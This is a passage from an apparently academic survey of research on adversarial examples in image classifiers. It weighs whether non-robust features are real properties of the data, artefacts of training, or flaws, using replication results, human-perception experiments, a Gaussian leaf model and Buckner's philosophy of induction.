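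That very low score may also arise because the term that keeps the ten networks' predictions correct adds hidden evidence for the true class. The classifier would then learn to associate that evidence with the wrong label. Random labels avoid this problem because they have no relation to the true class. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues rebuilt both versions and got 7.8% with the fixed rule and 11.3% with random labels. The second figure is close to chance, so the perturbations do seem to contain almost nothing a new classifier can use.

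The rows for the standard attack also qualify Ilyas and colleagues' finding that a fixed-rule classifier relies more on the hidden signal than on the visible one. In Nakkiran's version, the classifier relied slightly more on the hidden signal under one kind of attack and less on it under the other. His attacks were larger and took only ten steps, and he used a smaller network. How strongly a network relies on the hidden features, whatever they are, depends on details like these.

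Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones. Black pixels have a value of −1 and white pixels +1, each pixel is randomly shifted by up to 0.1 either way, and a tenth of the images are mislabelled. A rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse its classification of almost every test image.

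The network learned the sensible rule first, and it was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. To fit the mislabelled images as well, it had to answer "white" for some black images that differ from their correctly labelled neighbours only in faint noise. This requires its answer to change abruptly in response to tiny differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity on other images. The vulnerability does not appear if either the wrong labels or the pixel noise is removed.

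Real datasets contain wrong labels too. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found several in MNIST and CIFAR, and identified such errors as one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Removing them was not enough to make networks robust. They also attribute vulnerability to standard training, which favours simple boundaries between classes that can be less robust than complicated ones. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved for certain tasks and simple networks that ordinary training produces non-robust features, which adversarial training can then make robust. On those tasks, whether the network's version of a pattern is fragile depends on the training procedure. A rival explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. But in a toy model in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026),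 adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust features even where the network had room for all of them.

Engstrom and colleagues, who include Ilyas, conceded in reply that there are two kinds of adversarial example. Some exploit flaws in the classifier that have nothing to do with telling new images apart, and better training could remove them. Others work by reversing features that help with classification. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to deny that the first kind occurs, though their paper's title might suggest otherwise. They meant to show that the second kind occurs too, so networks would still be vulnerable if every flaw were removed. They also say they do not hold that vulnerability comes purely from the dataset, since perhaps only certain network designs can learn the features responsible.

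### Telling the two kinds apart

If an attack can exploit either a useful feature or a flaw, how often does it do each? Crawford and colleagues measure this by asking whether other networks notice the change. As in their check on the robustified set, they used four more networks for each one attacked, and averaged the four outputs into a single answer $\tilde f$. Their measure is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}.$$

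Here $x_{src}$ is the original image, $x_{adv}$ is the attacked one, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. $\rho$ is the average distance between the outputs for two ordinary images, one from each of the classes concerned. A value of 1 means that the four networks' outputs differ as much between the photograph and its altered copy as between, for example, a typical dog and a typical truck. A value near 0 means that the outputs hardly differ, so the attack has found an adversarial bug, a flaw in one network.

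The table shows what share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers scored below 0.10. Each size is the most the attacker could change each value, in brightness steps out of 255. Dashes mark sizes the paper does not report for that classifier.

| Attack size | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
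| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against a standard classifier, the weakest attacks mostly find bugs, and attacks of 8 steps almost never do. Exploiting a bug apparently takes a smaller change to the image than reversing a shared feature, but when larger changes are allowed, the standard attack mostly reverses shared features. The adversarially trained classifier shows the same shift at larger attack sizes. Its high shares of bugs are based on fewer successful attacks, since it still classified 78.8% of attacked images correctly at 5 steps, compared with 0.7% for the standard classifier. The 0.10 cut-off for counting a success as a bug is also a choice, and a stricter limit of 0.01 would count only 23.1% of the successes at 1 step as bugs.

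Sharpness-aware training, the middle column, steers a model towards weights that can shift slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of bugs but did not make shared features harder to reverse. The average change needed to reverse them was 0.38 after both standard and sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This suggests that bugs and fragile features are separate weaknesses, since reducing the first did not affect the second.

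Crawford and colleagues also tested adversarial examples by applying the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples still produced the attacker's answer, while 85.7% of those built by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. Bugs depend on an exact arrangement of pixel values, which a slight rotation disrupts.

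Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of feature lie on a continuous spectrum. Their measure can only partly show which features are real, because the four networks it uses have the same design, training procedure and dataset as the network under attack. If all four respond to a perturbation, the cause is more general than one unlucky training run, but it could still be specific to that kind of network rather than a property of photographs.

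### Learning without labels

To find out whether the hidden features are a habit of one kind of learning, Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, gave them to four kinds. One was supervised learning, the ordinary method in which the network sees the labels. The other three are self-supervised, meaning that the network first learns from images alone:

- Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of an image, with different crops and colours for instance, and trains the network to give the copies similar outputs.
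- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in from the rest.
- Diffusion models learn to restore images after someone has added random noise.

In each case Li and colleagues then kept the network fixed, trained one simple layer on top of it with labels, and tested the combination on ordinary images. For this purpose they redefine a feature as a filter $g$, which turns an image into another image containing only some of its information. The usefulness of $g$ for a learning method $T$ on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, written $U(g,\mathcal{D},T)$, is the test accuracy after that method has trained on filtered images. Some methods do worse than others even on unfiltered images, so Li and colleagues divide by the accuracy each reaches with those, $U(\mathcal{D},T)$, and take the lowest result over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of four methods:

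$$\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\frac{U(g,\mathcal{D},T)}{U(\mathcal{D},T)}.$$

A feature's cross-paradigm relative usefulness is 1 if every method does as well with it as with the full images. One poor result is enough to lower the score.

For the filtered images, they remade Ilyas and colleagues' robustified set and its control, whose features come from a standard network. They did this for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

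| | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-paradigm score | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, cross-paradigm score | 0.672 | 0.134 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised learning only | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion model only | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Non-robust features help supervised learning considerably but help a diffusion model little, while robust features help both about equally. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and so not truly useful. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

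The scores are low but not zero. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.433 with the non-robust features. A contrastive model in the same paper classified 78.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 0.433 of that is about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

One objection is that the test is unfair because a supervised network supplied the non-robust features, so they would suit supervised learners. Li and colleagues make the good point that a supervised network also supplied the robust features, which transferred well. They also extracted non-robust features from the three self-supervised methods. Those from a contrastive network gave a contrastive learner 60.0% accuracy, but gave a supervised learner only 18.7%, a diffusion model 13.7% and masked image modelling 10.1%. Those from a diffusion model gave a diffusion model 31.1% and every other method at most 18.1%. Non-robust features therefore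 do favour the method they came from, as the objection says, but this is very nearly what Li and colleagues were claiming.

The way the two sets were built weakens this answer. The robust images could change without limit, so a picture that began as a ship can end up looking like a frog. The non-robust images could change by only 0.5 in total, which leaves a ship with a faint overlay. A method that learns by filling in or restoring pixels will probably learn mostly about the ship, because the overlay hardly affects how well it does. The self-supervised methods may therefore have missed the hidden features because those features were faint, and a comparison with equally strong signals could come out closer. On the current evidence, the hidden features pass the second standard only weakly.

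How well attacks transfer between networks also depends on how the networks were trained. Adversarial examples made for a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to supervised networks of two other designs, but poorly to a contrastive network built on a ResNet. The separation between training methods is not complete, however. An attack aimed at the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version lowered it to 33.2%. The simplified attack just pushed the network's features for the altered image away from those for the original.

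Li and colleagues found that the robust features were not reliably robust either. With the robustified images, the worst of the four methods had 0.23% accuracy under attack. Even for supervised learning, accuracy under attack ranged from 8.2% to 20.8%, depending on how they flipped, cropped and recoloured the training images. They take this as evidence that data alone cannot account for vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues reply that a dataset doesn't determine its features, because what counts as a feature depends on how a network processes the input. If they are right, there is no clear answer to whether the features belong to the data or to training.

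### Small parts of familiar things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many of the hidden features are tied to features people see, such as ears and whiskers, whereas both sides of the dispute treat the two as separate. A standard network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" very well but covers few pixels, so a small perturbation can fake or erase it. The texture looks meaningless on its own, but in an ordinary photograph it appears as part of a dog's nose. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled with robust ones, and contrast them with features that respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would recognise.

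Their test combines the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues by training classifiers on relabelled images and testing them on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If robust and non-robust features were independent, a classifier that had learned only non-robust features should do no better than chance on images that contain only robust ones.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with random labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on images rebuilt from networks at four levels of robustness. The classifier trained with fixed-rule labels scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. Guessing would score 10%. Springer and colleagues ran the same test on small versions of ImageNet images in nine classes, where the fixed-rule classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. They estimated that guessing would score about 11%, which would be too low if some classes have many more images than others.

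The CIFAR-10 figures for random labels are weak evidence, since they are no higher than the 23.5% that Goh got on ordinary photographs using only leaked robust features. The fixed-rule classifier is better evidence, even though it scored only just above guessing. It learned to associate every robust feature with the wrong class, so its accuracy on images containing only robust features should have fallen below 10%. Something must have offset that effect, and Springer and colleagues think it was the entangled features. Their inference holds only if the rebuilt images contain no separate non-robust features, which the 2026 replication makes doubtful.

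Another result fits the idea that each network learns its own selection of small parts. Springer and colleagues tested a standard classifier on images rebuilt from other networks' features. It classified 58.3% of them correctly when the other network was also standard, and 79.9% when the other network had a little adversarial training. If images of dogs contain dozens of predictive bits of texture and each standard network learns different ones, two such networks will share less with each other than either shares with a network that responds to larger parts. Adversarial examples designed to produce a chosen wrong answer also transferred much better when they were made by attacking a slightly robust network.

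Entanglement only partly undermines the claim that these features are alien. An entangled feature relates to something people know, such as a nose, and looks like noise mainly because a perturbation shows the fragment without the nose. It may also meet the third standard, since whiskers are part of a cat, unlike the green background behind a frog. But Springer and colleagues claim only that some non-robust features are like this. They did not trace a particular feature to a particular nose or ask people to identify anything.

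### Lens flares and green emeralds

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) rejects the choice between signal and noise and proposes a third category, the artefact. An artefact is a by-product of the way an instrument or method processes its input, and it can still be useful for prediction. Buckner accepts that at least a good part of the hidden features are not noise, because they predict labels on new images, but it doesn't follow that they are properties of the things in the pictures.

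Lens flare is his simplest example. From the bright discs and streaks in a photograph taken toward the sun, a viewer can tell where the light is and how strong it is. But nobody standing in the scene would see them, and their shape depends as much on the lens as on the sun. Photographers aren't fooled because they know how flares arise.

Buckner also gives an example from his own life. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine, in which a jagged, shimmering arc spread across his field of vision. He had such migraines nowhere else in the country, so the arc perfectly predicted that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day. The light in the forest and his visual cortex produced the arc together, so it was not a feature of the forest itself.

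The Gibbs phenomenon, a mathematical case, is closer to what a network does. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level before settling. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot shows very accurately where the jump is but gives a poor estimate of how high the signal goes. Networks that generate images have produced a similar by-product, faint checkerboard patterns that can indicate where the edges of objects lie. Researchers traced these patterns to one step in how the networks build an image and found ways to reduce them.

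Buckner contrasts this with bird vision. Many animals, including birds, have an extra kind of colour-detecting cell and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who dismissed them could not explain why a mating display works. A hidden feature might be like the plumage rather than the flare, so people's failure to see it does not settle whether it is real.

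Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but people expect the next one to be green, even after that date. Goodman concluded that "green" has little in its favour beyond long use. W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that had helped their ancestors, which is some reason to trust those similarities. Networks have no such ancestry, and Buckner suggests that their hidden features may support sound predictions even though no person would find them natural. He speculates that this could happen in protein folding, where a network might predict a protein's shape from patterns spread over the whole chain that no chemist could grasp.

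Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what people want it for. J. J. Abrams filled his *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, so they are part of the picture, though a viewer could still mistake one for a phaser beam.

To tell artefacts from real features, Buckner wants researchers to classify the hidden features and find out which design choices produce each type, as they did with checkerboard artefacts. He also recommends triangulation, a practice from sociology in which researchers study the same question with several unlike methods and trust an answer more if it recurs. The experiments of Li and colleagues, three years later, amount to such a check, and their results suggest that the hidden features are more like artefacts than real properties of the data. But supervised networks of different designs do agree on these features, so the source of the artefacts would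 have to be something broad, such as learning from labels. Artefacts can also be entangled with real properties of the data, as a lens flare depends on the sun, which makes the two harder to separate.

Buckner's last test is intervention. If a person with a migraine sees an arc over a forest, medicine that stops the migraine removes the arc and leaves the forest unchanged, which shows that the arc was never part of the forest. The test works poorly on photographs, because altering the pixels leaves the dog itself unchanged, whether the alteration reverses a hidden feature or paints out the ears. It would work better in a science that can manipulate the object being studied. If chemists could use a network's hidden pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way, Buckner would count that as strong evidence that the pattern was not a mere artefact. He does not require intervention in every field,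 and allows that some sciences might accept a pattern that recurs across many different situations.

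## Is adversarial vulnerability a fact about people or about models?

Standard training does not discourage a classifier from using predictive features that people do not recognise, whether those features belong to photographs or to the way networks learn. It also does not require the classifier to give the same answer for two pictures that look the same to a person. People add that requirement when they compare a picture of a dog with a faintly altered copy and find that the network calls the copy a truck. On this view, calling the answer an error assumes a human idea of similarity, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability human-centric.

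A modest version of the view is only that people choose which changes count as small. A bolder version is that the network isn't really mistaken, because it has followed good evidence that people miss. The 2019 paper contains a mathematical model in which the bolder version is true.

### Two species of leaf

The model's data are points drawn from two bell-shaped clouds, one for each label:

$$y\in\{-1,+1\}\ \text{with equal chance},\qquad x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\,\Sigma_*).$$

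The vector $\mu_*$ is the centre of the cloud labelled +1, and the other cloud's centre is $-\mu_*$. The matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how widely the points spread in each direction. A classifier estimates both from examples, using the values $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that make those examples most probable, and then labels a point $x$ with the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the estimates are exact, no other classifier is more accurate on this data.

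Suppose the points are leaves from two species, with length and width measured in centimetres from the midpoint between the species' averages. Leaves of the +1 species are on average 2 cm longer and 0.3 cm wider than the midpoint, and those of the other species are 2 cm shorter and 0.3 cm narrower. Within each species, length and width vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 cm and 0.1 cm. Length alone would identify 97.7% of leaves and width alone 99.9%.

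The classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 2 for length and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for width. A centimetre of width therefore counts fifteen times as much as a centimetre of length. Using both, the classifier is right 99.98% of the time.

Suppose an adversary can shift each leaf's recorded length and width by a total straight-line distance of up to 0.6 cm. That distance is 0.6 standard deviations of length but six of width. The adversary therefore changes almost only the width, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 8.1%. If the limit were instead 0.6 standard deviations in any direction, accuracy would still be 99.87%. The leaves and the classifier are the same in both cases, and only the way of measuring the adversary's changes differs.

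Distance counted in standard deviations is called Mahalanobis distance, and Ilyas and colleagues treat it as the data's own metric. They proved that vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between that metric and the adversary's. Their proof uses an adversary who has no fixed limit but pays a price $C$ for distance. When the measurements are independent, with variances $s_1,\dots,s_d$, their formula for the rise in the classifier's loss becomes

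$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C s_i}{C s_i-1}\right)^2-d.$$

With $C=200$, the rise for the leaves is 3.01. It would be 0.04 if length and width had equal variances with the same total. For a given total variance, vulnerability is always lowest when the variance is equal in every direction, because an adversary's push of one centimetre then covers the same number of standard deviations in any direction.

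Adversarial training in this model finds the correct centre but deliberately misjudges the scatter. It learns

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which scatters equally in all directions, and $\lambda$ (lambda) gets smaller as the adversary's budget grows. When $\lambda$ is enormous, the formula gives back the true $\Sigma_*$. Otherwise it blends the data's metric with the adversary's. The theorem covers small budgets and ties $\lambda$ to the budget only loosely, so take $\lambda=1$ as an illustration. The learned variances are then 2.62 for length and 1.11 for width, as though widths scattered by about 1.05 cm rather than 0.1 cm. The weights become 0.76 and 0.27, and a centimetre of length now counts almost three times as much as a centimetre of width.

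| Leaf classifier | No attack | Attack of 0.6 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.98% | 8.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.2% | 92.9% |

Adversarial training also changes the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. The angle between that direction and the line joining the two species' averages falls from 78 degrees to 11. Ilyas and colleagues proved a worst-case version of this result and offer it as a reason why gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

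After the attack, the record of a typical leaf of the +1 species shows a length 2 cm above the midpoint and a width 0.3 cm below it. A real leaf with those measurements would be about 22,000 times more likely to come from the other species. The standard classifier therefore gives the best possible answer for these measurements when it assigns the leaf to the other species. That answer counts as wrong only because we know the record came from a +1 leaf. In this model, the bolder version of the human-centric view is correct.

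People label photographs of dogs and trucks by looking at them. If the pixels in a photograph of a dog are changed by two brightness steps and people still see a dog, then "dog" is the right label by the standard used for the training set. A network that gives a different answer is wrong, and we don't need a theory of similarity to show this. The argument doesn't apply where labels come from another source, such as a biopsy or the measured shape of a protein, because two inputs that look alike to a person may not share a label. Buckner points out that even Quine defended the human sense of similarity only on practical grounds, and expected mature sciences to discard it gradually.

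Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which some classifier is perfectly accurate and, by the human standard, perfectly robust, yet training with any standard loss produces an accurate but fragile one. Fragility on such data depends on which of several perfectly accurate classifiers the training finds, so it cannot be only a fact about people.

### What people see in patterns made for machines

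If people responded to the same patterns as networks, there would be much less reason to discuss how similar humans and machines are. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether they do by asking people to guess a network's answers. Most of their experiments used fooling images, which are patterns built from scratch so that a network confidently classifies them as an object. One is a round golden blob that the network AlexNet classified as a bagel.

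In the simplest experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time. Other experiments had people choose between the network's first and second choices, or from all 48 labels. One asked people what the image was instead of having them guess the network's label. Another used images that look like television static, and one used handwritten digits with some pixels changed. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was usually close to 90%.

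That measure is a poor guide to how much people and networks agree. In the 48-label experiments, a participant who matched the network on as few as two of the 48 images was counted as agreeing with it, and so were half of those who matched on exactly one. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would be counted as agreeing. They also reanalysed the results, using the average share of images on which a person and the network gave the same answer.

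| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, match one of 8 images to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
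| Altered digits, guess the network's answer | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

None of the 335 people in the 48-label experiments agreed with the network on half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues attribute the agreement there was largely to educated guessing. For example, one image that the network labelled a volcano contains a fluorescent orange curve. A person who has to choose between volcano and three random labels may well choose volcano. The choice became hard when the alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp, which can also show such a curve. Across ten images, average agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with alternatives chosen in this way, where chance was 25%. The network had assigned its labels from a set of 1,000 with over 99% confidence.

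A few images did resemble their labels, such as a pattern that looks like a chain-link fence. But when people saw other patterns that the same network had put in the same categories, they agreed with the network less often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images to fool AlexNet and a ResNet-18, and people matched these to categories no better than chance.

The most informative experiment used 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label over 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time when the person was offered competing labels. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks. The ten networks therefore share some way of classifying these images that people lack, as the human-centric view would predict.

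However, fooling images are an odd test of that view, because they can differ from a photograph by any amount and most contain no object that people could recognise. They show that people cannot reliably interpret patterns made for a network, but we can't infer from this how people respond to a faint change in an ordinary picture.

### Small changes and unlimited time

In the first experiment of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), 38 people saw real photographs very briefly, each followed by a patterned mask, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. Some images carried a perturbation that pushed networks toward the wrong class and changed each pixel value by at most 32 of 255 steps. As a control, other images carried the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength but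 ruins its effect on networks. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up, by between 4 and 9 percentage points.

Changes of 32 steps are large enough that they might have hidden the parts of the picture people needed. So the team ran three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, using changes of 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. Each trial showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. In the best of these designs, one copy was perturbed toward "cat", for example, and the other toward "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which copy looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. The original photograph might show an omelette, so neither answer was sensible. Because the question changed between blocks, people could not improve their score by always choosing the cleaner or the noisier copy.

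People chose the copy predicted by the networks' responses more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points when averaged over all sizes of change. The effect grew with the size of the change and was still present at 2 steps, where people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials. The effect at 2 steps was about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. A network not used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

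The changes in the relabelled training sets, which Ilyas and colleagues never tested on people, are about two steps in size. "Imperceptible" is therefore slightly too strong for changes of this size, at least when people have time to compare two copies. In terms of the leaf classifier, people behave as if they gave the fine detail a small weight rather than none, so it decides their choice only when the two pictures are otherwise equal.

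People's responses to adversarial perturbations probably depend partly on shape. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made with convolutional networks and with self-attention networks, which combine information from across the whole image at once. When people were asked which of two altered images looked more like the target class, they chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and the stronger the edges in one version, the more likely people were to choose it. This fits Springer and colleagues' proposal that many hidden features are fragments of visible ones.

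The most important result on the question of error comes from a side check. When people had to classify single altered images, they made relatively few mistakes in identifying the original object, even at 16 steps. A network that changes its answer at 2 steps is therefore wrong by the labels people would give.

### Attacks that change the picture

That conclusion weakens when the attacked network is robust, because an attacker then has to change something that people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. It reached 74% accuracy when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, three points above the previous record. They then showed people images that had fooled the network, including a horse that no longer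 looked like a horse. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked images, so a person graded on those labels would score only about 90%.

The network failed on 26% of attacked images. If all the images with outdated labels are among those failures, roughly four in ten of its apparent errors were not errors. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem with larger changes to handwritten digits. The limit of 8 steps is a human choice meant to approximate "changes that people ignore", and it does so imperfectly on 32-by-32 pictures.

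The remaining errors, about 16 percentage points, still count as mistakes when judged against human labels. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy, which is close to their estimate of human performance, but reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They equate this to about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end processors.

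Two years later the gap had not closed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. They trace this to the sheer size of the region of images that a network assigns to a class. To map the region for "cat", they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a cat. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio

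$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is here the amount of variation along direction $j$. The ratio is 1 if all the variation runs along one line, and equals the number of directions if it is the same in each.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The images that a standard network assigned to any one class had a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. On this account, the network's "cat" region spans almost every dimension of the space of possible images, so every image of a dog or truck lies close to some part of it. In a simplified geometric model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rose from very low to full.

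The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets every image a search could find that the network calls a cat against ordinary photographs, rather than against every image a person would accept as a cat. People still recognise a cat in a grainy photograph, and grain can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. Starting each search from noise also adds variety to the results. Comparing networks with one another is fairer because the same procedure applies to all of them. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, though even the most robust had regions far larger than the set of real photographs.

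A classifier that confidently labels noise as a cat is a clear example of a fault that only a human standard can identify. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of noise, so its labels cannot be used to judge the answer.

### Wrong answers without an adversary

In the 2019 discussion of the paper, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks disputed the human-centric view that a network's reliance on fragile features is a problem only by human standards. They argued that the same reliance makes networks fail under ordinary corruption such as noise and blur, and that adversarial examples are one symptom of a wider weakness. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a related theoretical claim by Ford and colleagues that in spaces with very many dimensions, any classifier, human or machine, that makes some mistakes on noisy inputs must also have adversarial examples. The medical image results fit Gilmer and Hendrycks's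 argument, since the hidden features were of little use on most of those tasks once the scans were noisy or blurred.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Natural Jammers* that fragile features also mislead networks on unaltered, undamaged photographs. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which span 1,000 classes.

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
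|---|---|---|
| **Standard network right** | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| **Standard network wrong** | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The standard network is more accurate overall, at 76.15% against 70.4%, but the robust network correctly classifies 2,140 images that the standard one gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues call these images jammed and argue that fine detail in them contradicts the visible object and overrides it.

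Their filtering test removes fine detail from the images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with broad waves for large shapes and fine waves for texture and sharp edges. After a filter removed the finer waves, the standard network got 31.8% of the jammed images right, about 680 of them. On the images that both networks had got right, the same filter lowered the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1%, a loss of about 4,900 images. On the 5,002 images that only the standard network had got right, a harsher filter cut its accuracy to 23.7%. So the standard network needs fine detail to classify many images correctly, although removing that detail also corrects some of its errors.

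The recovery on jammed images is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang and colleagues picked those images because the standard network got them wrong, so its accuracy on them starts at zero and any change to its answers can only raise it. Many of the images also seem to be borderline, since the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 52%. The recovery would show that fine detail in particular causes the errors only if the filter corrected more jammed images than an equally disruptive change that leaves the detail in place.

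When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% off the edges of every image and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 of the 2,140 images were no longer jammed. But 873 others became jammed, so the total changed little. They read this as evidence that the interference depends on an exact alignment between fine detail and the layout of the picture, and that cropping breaks that alignment in some images and creates it in others. The numbers would also look like this if these images were borderline and any small change could switch them between jammed and not jammed.

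Zhang and colleagues tested whether the fine detail is harmful by itself by combining the fine waves from a jammed image with the broad waves of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the hybrid the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairings. When they split a jammed image and recombined its own pieces, it kept its wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the procedure itself did no damage. The fine detail evidently doesn't produce the same wrong label when it is moved to another image. The test is severe, though, because the host images were easy for the network and there were 999 other labels it could have given.

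Two standard networks trained from different random starts would also disagree on some images, each getting right what the other got wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many, so we cannot tell how much of the 2,140 has to do with robustness. Their figures suggest that it may be little. When they repeated the count with robust networks trained against attacks of different strengths, the number of jammed images fell from 2,317 with the weakest attacks to 2,140 and then 1,807 with the strongest. If robust training revealed jamming, stronger training should reveal more of it. Part of the fall comes from the strongest network's lower accuracy, but jammed images also decline from 6.3% to 5.8% of the images each robust network got right. Extending the trend back to no adversarial training suggests that a second standard network might disagree with the first at least as often.

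Different pairs of networks also produced different jammed images. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the strength of the adversarial training, 40% to 47% of the images jammed in either version were jammed in both. Between network designs, the overlap was usually below 15%. These are errors by ImageNet's labels, but they depend mostly on the particular networks rather than on something misleading in the photograph.

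Ordinary corruption is better evidence against the bolder version of the human-centric view than the jammed images are. Nobody designs the noise in a scan to fool a network, and the noise doesn't change the correct diagnosis. People do choose which changes are worth testing, such as 8 brightness steps but not 80, and Bartoldson and colleagues show that they sometimes choose badly. But for any given picture, the task's labels determine whether the network's answer is right, and a classifier that relies on fragile features gets some answers wrong even without an adversary.

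## Do explanations made to look sensible hide what the classifier uses?

An engineer who wants to catch such errors before a classifier goes into use might run an explanation method to see which features it relies on. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that a preference for natural-looking results hides some of these features, and they named three methods: a way of reconstructing images from a network's internal features, feature visualisation, and SmoothGrad, which cleans up saliency maps by averaging. They also concluded more broadly that no explanation of a standard classifier can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. Both claims rest on argument, because their experiments dealt with training sets and classifiers rather than explanation methods.

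### The argument and its gaps

The broader conclusion needs three premises:

- Standard classifiers rely on non-robust features.
- People find non-robust features meaningless.
- A faithful explanation shows the features that the classifier relies on.

If all three hold, a faithful explanation of a standard classifier has to show people something they find meaningless.

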